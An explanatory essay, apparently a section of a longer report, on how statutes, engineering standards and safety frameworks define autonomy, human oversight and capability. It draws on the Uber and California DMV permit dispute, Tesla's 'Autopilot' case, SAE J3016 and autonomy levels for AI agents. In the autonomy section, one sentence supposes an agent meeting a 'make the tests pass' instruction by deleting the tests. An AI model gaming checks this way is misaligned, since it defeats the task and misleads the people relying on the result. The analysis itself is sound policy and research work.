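# How laws, standards and safety frameworks define autonomy, human oversight and capability

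## What a definition does in a rule, and why these three words are disputed

Rules about artificial intelligence appear in statutes, engineering standards, contracts and government departments' directives to their own staff. They also appear in safety frameworks, where AI developers set out which model abilities will lead them to apply which safeguards. Whoever drafts a rule has to say which systems it covers and what people must do about them, often using the words "autonomous", "human oversight" and "capability". Each of these terms has several meanings, which readers can overlook because the words seem ordinary. Those meanings can lead to different results when someone applies the rule to an actual system.

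A legal definition fixes what a term means inside a rule. Lawyers keep it separate from the provision that uses the term. For example, "this regulation applies to AI systems" is a provision about scope, and "AI system means..." is a definition. Schuett (2019) argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that a legislature should not write the provision unless it can also write a good definition.

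### Three jobs

Definitions help determine whom or what a rule covers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts duties on "providers" and "deployers". According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a survey of more than forty AI rules, a provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and distributes it under its own brand, while a deployer uses one in its operations. Someone who uses a chatbot at home to plan a holiday is neither, so these duties don't apply to them.

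A definition can also trigger an extra duty for someone the rule already covers. Under the AI Act, a developer that releases a general-purpose model (one that can do many tasks) under an open-source licence is exempt from some documentation duties. The exemption does not apply if the model counts as having "systemic risk", a term the Act ties to "high-impact capabilities", so the developer's duties depend partly on a judgement about what its model can do.

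Finally, a definition settles what satisfies a duty. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight, so a company needs to know what counts as oversight. The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, says human input into a decision must be "meaningful". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that academic papers, suppliers' publicity and working systems rarely make clear how to achieve this.

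A word's function in a rule determines what a company gains by stretching its meaning. Some protections in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives a firm that wants to avoid them a reason to point to a human somewhere in the process. Wilson and colleagues describe the same incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. A token reviewer could take a decision outside the GDPR rule altogether, whereas Article 14 would still apply and the company would cite the token reviewer to show that it complied.

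Kyrychenko and colleagues also describe a "human oversight paradox", in which the law demands human control of systems that by nature act without it. "Paradox" is probably too strong, because a system can take each step alone while a person checks its work every evening. Whether autonomy and oversight conflict depends on what the drafter meant by each word.

### One clause, three systems

Suppose a city council adopts a rule requiring anyone who operates software that "acts without human intervention" to test it beforehand and keep a log of what it does. The council is worried about software that could do serious damage before anybody notices.

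A thermostat reads the temperature and switches the boiler on and off all day in an empty house. On a plain reading, the clause covers the thermostat, so its owner has to keep a log. Lawyers call such a clause over-inclusive, meaning it covers cases outside the rule's purpose. The fault is common. Schuett notes that industrial robots and vending machines can both physically manipulate their surroundings, so a definition based on that ability would treat them alike despite their very different risks.

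The spam filter is harder to classify. It acts alone on every message, and a lost job offer is a real harm, though a smaller one than the council had in mind. The user can also retrieve the message from the junk folder. The clause doesn't specify whether that counts as human intervention or whether intervention has to come before the filter acts.

A coding agent is a program built around a language model that takes a task in ordinary words, writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. This is the sort of software the council was worried about. But suppose the vendor ships it with a setting that makes the user approve each command, and the user presses "approve" two hundred times in an afternoon without reading any of them. The operator can argue that the clause does not apply because a human intervened two hundred times. The clause is therefore under-inclusive, meaning that it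 misses a case it was intended to cover. Schuett, following the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, gives another example. If a law defined AI as a system that achieves its goals, it would not cover a self-driving car that could not reliably identify pedestrians.

Rewording the definition only partly solves the problem. "Acts without the *possibility* of human intervention" excludes the thermostat, because anyone can turn the dial, but it also excludes the coding agent, because anyone can close the window. "Acts for more than one hour without human intervention" covers the thermostat again, and a vendor can avoid it by having the agent pause every fifty minutes. Adding "and could cause serious harm" gets closer to what the council wanted, but leaves someone else to decide what serious harm is.

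### Autonomy

These words are disputed partly because "without human intervention" can refer to a single moment, a stretch of time, or the initial choice of what to do.

Independence at one moment means that no person approves or performs the step. The thermostat has this completely. A 2023 United Kingdom government white paper, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, describes autonomous systems as able to "make decisions without the express intent or ongoing control of a human". Ongoing control concerns the moment of action, while express intent concerns whether anyone wanted the result. A missile flying to the target its operator picked is under no ongoing control, but the operator intended the result. A definition in the United States defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019 refers to systems that perform tasks "without *significant* human oversight", which allows for degrees of oversight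 but does not explain how to measure them.

Autonomy can also mean how long a system works before a person looks at the result. People who use the word this way usually mean the length of a connected piece of work, in which later steps depend on earlier ones and an early mistake carries through to the end. If running time alone counted, a thermostat would be highly autonomous, since it can run for years. In the usual sense, a coding agent that works for six hours on one program is autonomous, while a spam filter that makes a million separate decisions probably isn't.

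The last sense of autonomy is the choice of goals. A system could act alone at every step for a week and have no autonomy of this kind. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system in 2019 as one that works toward "human-defined objectives", and the European Commission used the same phrase in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Both definitions assume that a person chose the goal. Read strictly, they would exclude a system that set its own objectives, which is presumably the kind regulators would most want to cover. It can also be unclear in practice whether a system has chosen a goal or only a means. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might decide that the quickest way is to delete the tests.

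### Human oversight

In its weakest sense, oversight means that a person is present somewhere in the process and the organisation can point to them. Wilson and colleagues think that the popular phrase "human in the loop" often means no more than this. They trace the loop to engineering work on remotely operated machines, where sensors sent information to a person and the person sent instructions back. They argue that systems that recommend a loan decision or a medical referral mostly have no such way for a person to send instructions back, so the reassurance people take from the phrase comes from a different kind of machine.

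A stronger sense is the ability to intervene. Engineers writing about military, aviation and vehicle systems use "human on the loop" for a person who could step in but does not have to. Besides a stop button, that person needs to see what is happening, understand it in time and have the authority to stop it.

The strongest sense is effect: the human's involvement changes outcomes for the better. There is reason to doubt that this follows from the other two senses. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that humans and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Where the AI was better than the human, adding the human made the result worse. A rule that requires presence therefore can't be relied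 on to produce effect. Oversight can still be useful, since a reviewer may be there to take responsibility or hear an appeal, and an average over many studies is weak evidence about one well-designed system.

The main reason not to simply require effect is that it is hard to prove. An inspector can check presence from a staff rota, but checking effect requires some idea of what would have happened without the person. Counting how often the person overruled the machine isn't enough to show this, because someone who never overrules it may be watching a very good system or may have stopped paying attention.

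### Capability

In its simplest sense, "capability" means test performance. A model that does well on a benchmark, a standard set of questions with a scoring method, is taken to have the ability being tested. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as an implicit assumption among researchers. But a single benchmark often mixes several abilities. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives the example of a broad knowledge test that contains simple recall, common-sense judgement and multi-step reasoning. It proposes defining capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar questions, whichever benchmark they come from.

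In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room he will make mistakes, but he has not lost the skill. He might also sort a tray of vases perfectly without having the skill, because he has memorised those vases or because the forgeries happen to be the ones in the worst condition. A test score can therefore understate or overstate a capability.

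Both kinds of false success occur in real models. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, did well at judging whether one statement follows from another largely by using crude rules, such as answering yes whenever the two shared enough words. When the researchers wrote questions for which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had largely memorised a dataset for testing reasoning about cause and effect.

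Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More precisely, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions (such as the wording of the prompt and the software around the model) under which, across a range of test questions, its output succeeds at X whenever an attempt at X is the best explanation of that output. They put "tried" in quotation marks because they make no claim about whether the model has a will. Their behavioural check for trying is whether the output changes when the question changes in a way that matters to X, and stays the same when the change is irrelevant.

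To test whether a model can add, an evaluator asks it for 23 + 34 and gets 57. The answer should change if 24 replaces 23, but not if "the sum of" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to reply "57" to everything gets the original question right but fails this check. The evaluator discards such answers, looks at how reliably the model succeeds on the rest, and repeats the test under different background conditions.

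Harding and Sharadin admit most of the gaps in their account. The check can't distinguish between two abilities that always produce the same outputs. It is also hard to use for translation, where almost any change to the input is relevant. A third problem arises if safety training works so well that a model would never try to write hate speech, whatever anyone typed. Most people would then say that the model couldn't write it, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin suggest an amendment from the philosophy of action, which also requires the model to have some available action that would lead to the result.

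For a drafter, the important words in their definition are "some set of background conditions". They point to a second sense of capability, the best performance that testers can bring out. Trying to bring it out is called elicitation. One success shows that a model has the capability, but even a thousand failures don't show that it lacks it, because somebody may later find a better prompt. A rule that lets a company skip a safeguard when its model *cannot* do something therefore requires proof that there are no conditions under which it would succeed, unless the drafter limits the search. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets such a limit by defining a capability as the set of targets that a system can reach within a stated budget of work and a stated bound on its input. Few legal texts would adopt that language, but stating the budget seems like a good idea.

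Anyone defining capability must also choose how much help the model may have. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, separates "natural" capability, or performance without help, from "intrinsic" capability, or performance when the tester supplies correct results for the earlier steps the task depends on. Suppose a model fails a chemistry task unaided but passes once someone fills in the opening steps. A regulator worried about beginners would care more about the unaided result, while one worried about trained chemists should probably look at the aided result.

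The third sense is performance in use. Harding and Sharadin consider a chatbot with a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output. They say that the model keeps its general ability but the product as deployed lacks it. Applying a rule about what "the model" can do would then lead to the opposite conclusion from applying one about what "the system" can do. If someone copied the model without the filter, the danger would have gone undetected under the rule about the system. A system may also be able to do more in use than a test shows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a narrow ability can become consequential when used through a powerful interface, and that several moderate abilities may be enough for effective action inside a suitable workflow.

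None of these senses covers what a model tends to do. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model on human preferences mostly leaves its abilities unchanged but makes it try harmful things less often. If a company can satisfy a rule by showing that its model behaves well, the rule is about the model's tendencies, even if it uses the word "capability".

### Why the arguments last

The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that some disputes about a word would continue even if people noticed that they were using it for several things, though perhaps each of the disputes above would end. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) describes concepts, such as art and democracy, whose proper use inevitably involves endless disagreement about what that use is. His conditions for such a concept are fairly strict. People must use it to credit a valued achievement. The achievement must be complex,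 so that people can rank its parts differently, and open, so that new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it. Each side must also recognise that others contest its use of the concept, and have some appreciation of their criteria.

He illustrates this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. It has no points or judges, and the champions are whoever plays best. One team bowls for speed, others might favour direction or spin, and each team's supporters call their own side the champions. Gallie himself raises the objection that the teams may simply be playing different games under one name. He answers that they share an exemplar, an earlier team or tradition that all of them accept as the way to play and that each has developed differently.

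Human oversight fits this description quite well. Saying that a system has it counts in the system's favor, people can rank its parts (information, time, authority, effect) in different orders, and new systems keep changing what it requires. Capability fits badly because it is mostly a descriptive word, and Gallie suspected that no purely descriptive concept would meet his conditions. Engineers who argue about whether a model "can" do something are often talking about different test conditions, and stating those conditions could settle much of the argument. Autonomy is somewhere in between, since the word is praise when applied to a person but closer to an accusation when applied to a weapon. If this sorting is right, a drafter can resolve much of the dispute over "capability" by choosing a sense and stating it. A definition of oversight will settle what counts for one law, but people will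 still argue about whether it is *real* oversight.

Even when nobody disputes a word's meaning, it is unclear whether the word applies in some cases. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether roller skates or a toy car count. Hart held that general words need a core of settled meaning if people are to communicate at all, and that a "penumbra" of debatable cases surrounds this core. Human invention keeps producing new ones. Logic can't decide these cases, so somebody has to take responsibility for a choice, guided by some idea of what the law ought to be. Lawyers call this feature of general words open texture.

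In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, a reply printed alongside Hart's article, Lon Fuller (1958) denied that even the core works as Hart described. He argued that the car is an easy case only because readers already know roughly what the rule is for. Suppose some citizens want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning nods off upright on a bench. Another man arrives with a blanket and pillow, and an officer arrests him before he has fallen asleep. Only the passenger was sleeping, but the law was evidently aimed at people like the other man.

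Like Fuller's sleeping passenger, the thermostat fits the words of the council's rule perfectly, but nobody would think it the target. To that extent Fuller seems right. But his approach requires readers to agree on the rule's purpose. As Fuller says, a noisy car must stay out of the park whether the rule protects quiet or safety. A silent electric scooter, however, is harmless if the rule protects quiet and dangerous if it protects safety. Companies also have to decide whether a rule applies to them before any judge has ruled on its purpose. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads Fuller as insisting that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. One can reject that sweeping claim and still think that drafters take a risk when they leave out the purpose.

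### What a good definition needs, and what it costs

Schuett turns these worries into six requirements, drawn mainly from EU and American law. A definition should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. It should be precise enough to make clear whether a particular case falls under it. It should be understandable, at least in principle, to people who are not experts, and practicable, so that they can apply it with little effort and the information they normally have. It should also be flexible enough to remain usable as technology changes.

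He then marked existing definitions of AI against the list, and conceded that the marking was subjective. They failed on over-inclusion, under-inclusion and precision, were debatable on understandability and practicability, and passed only on flexibility. He advises lawmakers to stop using "AI" to set the scope of a law and to name the sources of risk instead: how developers build a system, what people use it for and what it can do. Ideally, a law would combine all three, for example by covering facial recognition systems that police use and that developers built with a particular training method.

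He seems too optimistic about capabilities, which he counts as precise because a system either can physically manipulate its environment or can't. That works for a robot arm, but much less well for a language model whose success depends on the prompt, the tools and the tester's patience. His suggested definition of recursive self-improvement, an agent's ability to "iteratively improve its own performance", would arguably cover a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections.

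The requirements also conflict with each other, and precision costs money. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this trade-off in 1992 as a choice between rules and standards. A rule in this sense, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what is required, while a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves much of that to be decided later. Rules cost more to write, and standards cost more each time someone applies them.

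With invented figures, suppose that a rule costs 100 to draft and 1 per application, and a standard costs 10 to draft and 5 per application. For *n* applications the two cost the same when

100 + *n* = 10 + 5*n*,

which gives *n* = 22.5. At ten applications the standard is cheaper, 60 against 110. At a thousand the rule is much cheaper, 1,100 against 5,010. Technical change complicates this. If a precise rule about AI goes out of date every two years and the legislature has to pay the 100 again, the rule is worth having only if people apply it at least 23 times in each of those periods. The sum also leaves out the cost of wrong answers, and with dangerous systems that may be the largest cost of all.

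### The devices drafters use

Drafters use a handful of devices, and most texts combine them. The most rule-like is a number, such as a limit on training compute, the count of arithmetic operations that a developer used to train a model. A number is precise and fairly easy to check, but it is usually a proxy for what the rule is really about. Levels divide a continuous quality into steps. The best known are the six levels of driving automation in SAE J3016, an engineering standard that policy makers in the United States and the EU have taken up. Lists name the techniques or uses that count. Schuett thought that the lists annexed to the Commission's 2021 proposal almost entirely determined what counted, and that its definition of AI was an "empty shell".

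Other kinds of definition leave more to judgement. Tests of human involvement use phrases such as "solely" automated or "without human involvement", which share the ambiguities of the word "oversight". Definitions of AI have also long compared machines with people. In 1969 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. A drafter who uses this comparison has to say which person, since a beginner and an expert given a week would set very different standards.

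Examples and purpose clauses usually accompany one of the other devices. An example gives a case the drafter had in mind, which is roughly a case from Hart's core. A purpose clause states what the rule is for, as Fuller would want. With one, the thermostat's owner would probably not have had to keep the log. Some researchers have tested by experiment whether either device makes readers agree about the hard cases.

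## Autonomous vehicles: Uber, Tesla and the levels of driving automation

California's dispute with Uber was much like the hypothetical city council's in the last section. On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in Volvos that it advertised as self-driving. An employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when necessary. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required a permit from anyone testing an "autonomous vehicle" on public roads. The permit cost $150, and twenty other companies held one. Uber refused to apply, saying its cars were not autonomous.

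### Did the law cover Uber's cars?

The statute, which LegiScan reproduces, defined autonomous technology as technology with the "capability to drive a vehicle" without a person's "active physical control or monitoring". A vehicle was autonomous if it had such technology built in. The statute excluded cars whose driver-assistance systems, such as adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and traffic jam assist, could not drive the car without somebody controlling or monitoring it.

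Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving programme, based his argument on the word "monitoring" in the definition. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, he argued that the cars lacked the capability the definition required because a trained person had to watch them at all times. He said they worked like Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system for which the DMV required no permit, and complained that the DMV had never explained the difference to him.

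The DMV based its answer on the car's equipment. Hawkins's *Uber dismissed warnings about its illegal self-driving test for months, emails show* quotes a September email to Levandowski from the DMV's lawyer, Brian Soublet. Going by the pictures he had seen, Soublet thought the car fitted the definition because it was "equipped with autonomous technology". His formal letter on launch day, reprinted in Quartz's *California's DMV says Uber "must cease" operating its self-driving cars* (2016), used the same phrase and explained what permits were for. Testers had to show that they had insurance and trained drivers, and had to report collisions and disengagements, when someone had to switch the technology off for safety.

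Uber's reading fits the words quite well, since driving "without control or monitoring" ordinarily means driving without either. The "or" could also mean that a car counts as autonomous if it can drive without hands on the wheel, even if it still needs eyes on the road. But then Autopilot would count too, and the exclusion would no longer cover traffic jam assist, which it lists by name.

Soublet's reading has a gap, because equipment counted as autonomous technology only if it was capable of driving unwatched. The DMV's regulation added that a vehicle was autonomous "whether or not the technology is engaged". This rules out the argument that a human was driving at the time, but a company could still argue that its technology can't drive unwatched even when it is on.

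Whether Uber's technology could drive a car unwatched depends on how well a car has to drive before it counts as driving. Hawkins, who had ridden in one of the cars, describes it handling intersections, bridges and pedestrians for long stretches, with an occasional chime signalling the driver to take over. On launch day a camera filmed an Uber going through a red light. The company blamed human error, but Hawkins cites later New York Times reporting that the car had driven itself through the light, and that Uber's cars had failed to recognise five other traffic lights. The cars could drive unwatched in the sense that a learner can drive without an instructor. They surely had the capability on an empty, straight road, but the statute set no safety standard or minimum distance, so it left open which background conditions count, a question that Harding and Sharadin raise about language models.

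Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, made a stronger argument for the DMV's position than the DMV did. In *Uber must follow California's laws* (Robohub, 2016), he calls Uber's position "textually plausible but contextually untenable". Companies test a car to develop its capability to drive unmonitored, so a car under test usually lacks that capability. The statute's testing provisions required a person to monitor the car. If needing a monitor exempted a car from the law, the permit rules would not have applied to any test vehicle, including the 130 that the other twenty companies had registered. Schuett's warning about laws that define AI by its success applies almost exactly to this case. Smith had pointed out the flaw when Nevada was drafting the rules that California copied.

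This seems to settle what the legislature intended, but it doesn't answer Levandowski's best point, the comparison with Tesla. Smith replies that Uber called its cars self-driving and Tesla did not, and that Uber was driving its cars to develop the technology while Tesla's owners were mostly using theirs for transport. Those are sensible reasons to treat the companies differently, but neither appears in the definition, which depended only on what the technology could do.

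No court ruled on which reading of the definition was correct. On 16 December, the state Attorney General's office threatened to seek an injunction in a letter signed by Neri and Tigno (2016). The DMV acted more quickly by revoking the registrations of the sixteen cars a week after the launch. According to The Drive's *Emails Show Uber Argued With CA DMV for Months* (2017), it did so because Uber had failed to mark them as test vehicles. This reason assumed that the DMV's reading was correct, but the DMV did not have to prove it. Uber moved the cars to Arizona and, as Fortune (2017) reported, returned the following March and took the permit.

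It is odd that Uber fought so hard over $150, and Hawkins thinks the company probably didn't want to disclose how often its drivers had to take over. Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016) reports that Levandowski denied trying to avoid accident reports. He told reporters that such disclosure was important for building trust and that the regulation didn't apply.

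### How the SAE levels work

California fixed its definition by adopting terms from automotive engineering. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) records that participants at its workshops had recommended these terms to prevent ambiguity. Most of the terms come from J3016, a standard published by SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers). California's latest regulations still cite the April 2021 edition.

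J3016 starts from the *dynamic driving task*, the moment-to-moment work of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes choosing the destination and the route. Part of it is *object and event detection and response*, which means noticing, recognising and responding to things such as a load dropped by a lorry ahead. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the system can handle, such as dry motorways in daylight or one district of a city. If the system fails or leaves that domain, the *fallback* is for someone or something either to carry on driving or to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop in a safe place.

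The levels follow from asking who does each part.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
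| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

Warnings and emergency braking belong to Level 0 because they act only momentarily. At Level 2, the driver has to spot hazards such as a lorry's load in the road, even if the car has steered itself for an hour. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may look away but has to take over promptly if the system alerts them to do so. A Level 4 system has to handle the problem or stop by itself, so nobody in the car needs to be able to drive.

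J3016 assigns a level to each feature, so one car might have a Level 2 feature for motorways and a Level 4 feature for parking. The level depends on what the maker designed the feature to do, and J3016 sets no driving test. A feature designed for a driver who watches the road is Level 2, even after ten thousand miles in which the driver never had to touch the wheel. A feature with a worse record can be Level 4 if its maker designed it to drive without supervision. Under the 2021 edition, it is incorrect to classify a Level 4 design as Level 2 just because a test driver is supervising it. By that reasoning, Uber's Volvos were not Level 2 cars, since the company intended the technology to work without a driver eventually.

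Getting this into California law took several attempts. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) shows that the department deleted the capability wording from its testing regulation and defined a test vehicle as one that drives itself once someone switches the technology on, but needs a person, in the car or remote, to supervise it continuously. The need for supervision, which Uber had offered as its excuse, was now part of the definition. But the same regulation, published in full by the California DMV (2020), still excluded driver-assistance systems that couldn't perform the driving task without "active monitoring", so a company could have tried Uber's argument again. In 2024 the legislature added Levels 3, 4 and 5 to the statute, and the amended text in Legiplex keeps the old phrase about capability just above them.

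The regulations that the California DMV announced in April 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, are much harder to avoid. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Level 3 or above, and the presence of a person who monitors it "shall not affect" whether it is a test vehicle. Intent alone would have been a weak test, because a maker could avoid the rules by calling its feature Level 2. The DMV can therefore consider demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage when it decides whether a car is autonomous.

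### Tesla and what a name tells the buyer

Uber had told its customers that the cars were self-driving and the regulator that they weren't. The DMV later accused Tesla of a similar contradiction, but in Tesla's case buyers received both messages. *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case* (SCVNews, 2026) gives the DMV's account. From May 2021, according to the DMV, Tesla's marketing used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system "designed to be able to conduct short and long-distance trips" without any action by the person in the driver's seat. The DMV said that this amounted to advertising an autonomous car, and that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and still can't.

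After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for thirty days. In December the California DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and began calling its other driver-assistance product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The DMV accepted these changes and in February 2026 decided not to suspend Tesla's dealer licence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026).

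Tesla had already asked a court to reverse the order and let it use the old names again. In its 13 February filing, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), the company argued that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the car was not autonomous. The DMV maintained that the marketing had made drivers dangerously reliant on the technology.

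Tesla and the DMV are partly talking about different moments. Tesla may well be right about what a careful buyer knew on the day of purchase. The DMV is worried about the same buyer six months and a hundred uneventful trips later, when the disclaimer probably has less effect but the name is still in use. Even so, the DMV's remedy is modest. The new name keeps "self-driving" and adds "supervised", which takes a car out of the category of autonomous vehicles under the statute's old wording on monitoring.

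Tesla's customers had brought a separate claim. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Californians to sue as a class, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court did so because there was a lack of proof that every customer had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. The ruling doesn't settle whether Tesla's statements misled anyone.

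The sentence about trips that need no action from the driver could cause Tesla a different problem under the 2026 regulations. If a car is autonomous when its maker designed it with the goal of reaching Level 3, advertising such a design could be used as evidence against the company. Tesla would presumably answer that the sentence described a goal for later versions, but driving without human action was also a goal for later versions of Uber's test cars.

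### A definition that includes safety

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 includes performance in its definition of self-driving. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately. Ministers must set out safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

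Uber's Volvos would have failed this test, and so would a car that its maker called Level 4 but that kept missing red lights. In California, such a test would defeat the purpose of the permit rules by exempting the worst cars from them. It makes sense in Britain because a vehicle must pass to be authorised, and authorisation moves much of the legal responsibility for how it drives from the person in the driver's seat to a company. Makers who want authorisation will be tempted to exaggerate what their cars can do, whereas Uber was tempted to play it down. The Act also lets ministers reserve certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles, which would deal with a dispute like the one over "Autopilot" without a hearing about what each buyer understood.

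Somebody still has to decide what counts as safe enough. In 2017, California's DMV considered having independent testers put each car through a demonstration, but dropped the idea because it could not formulate pass and fail criteria that all the testers would apply in the same way. Under the British wording, assessors compare the car with a human driver, but they still need to work out how many miles it must drive, on which roads, and what kinds of mistake it can make, to show that it matches one.

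### Levels for AI agents

The SAE levels have appealed to people trying to describe AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels based on the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At the second, the user is a *collaborator*, who shares the planning and the work, and at the third a *consultant*, whom the agent asks for advice and preferences. At the fourth, the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck or needs permission for a step. At the highest, the user is an *observer*, who can watch the agent and shut it down but has no other part in what it does.

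Like the SAE, they treat the level as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A developer could take a very able model and make it ask before every step. This is useful for a regulator, who can ask for a lower level without asking for a worse model. The approach also shares the weakness of Level 2. A user given the role of "approver" may approve everything unread, like that coding agent's user, much as a driver can sit behind the wheel and look at a phone.

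Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried to determine an agent's level of autonomy from its code, which avoids the cost and danger of running it. Using AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, they scored five attributes as lower, middle or higher. Two concern impact, covering the actions the agent can take and the environment it acts in. The other three concern oversight: how the program organises the agents' interactions, whether they consult a human, and whether anyone can see what they are doing. Some of this is easy to find in the code, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Even "always" doesn't guarantee human input, because a developer can add an automatic reply that lets the agent continue if the human doesn't answer.

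Three researchers scored ten applications. In seven, the agents that did the work never consulted the user, and eight got the highest score for actions, mostly because they could run arbitrary code. To check whether the scores depended on the rater, the researchers calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It was 0.64 overall, which they call substantial, and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. The raters agreed fairly well about whether the code consulted a human but poorly about what the agent could do, partly because developers can add custom tools that a reader of the code has to track down. The sample was small, and all ten applications used the same framework.

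Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click. Their scale doesn't really settle the question, and they suggest that the answer may depend on what kind of action the human is approving. SAE can mostly avoid this problem because driving is one task whose parts engineers have listed, so "the entire dynamic driving task" means roughly the same thing for every car. No such list exists for an agent that might book a holiday and then rewrite a payroll system, so a regulator learns very little from a phrase like "does the whole task".

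The other SAE terms don't carry over well either. A car's operational design domain can be a set of roads and weather conditions, and the car can often detect that it has left them. By default, AutoGen runs code inside a container, a sealed-off part of the computer, which protects the machine but still allows internet access, so an agent there could reach almost anything with a web address. Fallback is even harder to apply to agents. A car that stops on the hard shoulder is usually safer than one that carries on with a failed sensor, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. Cihon and colleagues left fallback out of their scores, along with how specific an agent's goals are.

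It is also less clear whose design counts. A carmaker normally decides what its feature is for, but some applications in the study, such as AutoGen Studio, are platforms on which users build their own agents and choose how much freedom to give them. The framework's authors, the platform's developer and the user may therefore each have intended something different.

The biggest omission from the levels may be the choice of goals. J3016 leaves choosing a destination out of the driving task, so even a Level 5 car goes where somebody tells it to. The levels therefore cover independence at one moment and, to some extent, over a whole journey, but not in choosing what to do. This hardly matters for cars, but it matters more for an agent that breaks a vague instruction into goals of its own, or a weapon that selects its target.

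## Autonomous weapons: the Pentagon directive, the Geneva talks and the Anthropic contract

Most governments now use the term "autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon that picks and attacks its own target after a person switches it on. It doesn't have to look like a robot or contain artificial intelligence, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, and many military drones don't qualify because a remote pilot chooses their targets. The United States has had a written policy on such weapons since 2012, Directive 3000.09, which is an internal order governing what Pentagon staff may build and use. Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade discussing international rules. In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, in a dispute that was partly about the words "fully autonomous weapons".

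### What the directive counts as autonomous

The January 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated", "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed the missing word, but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

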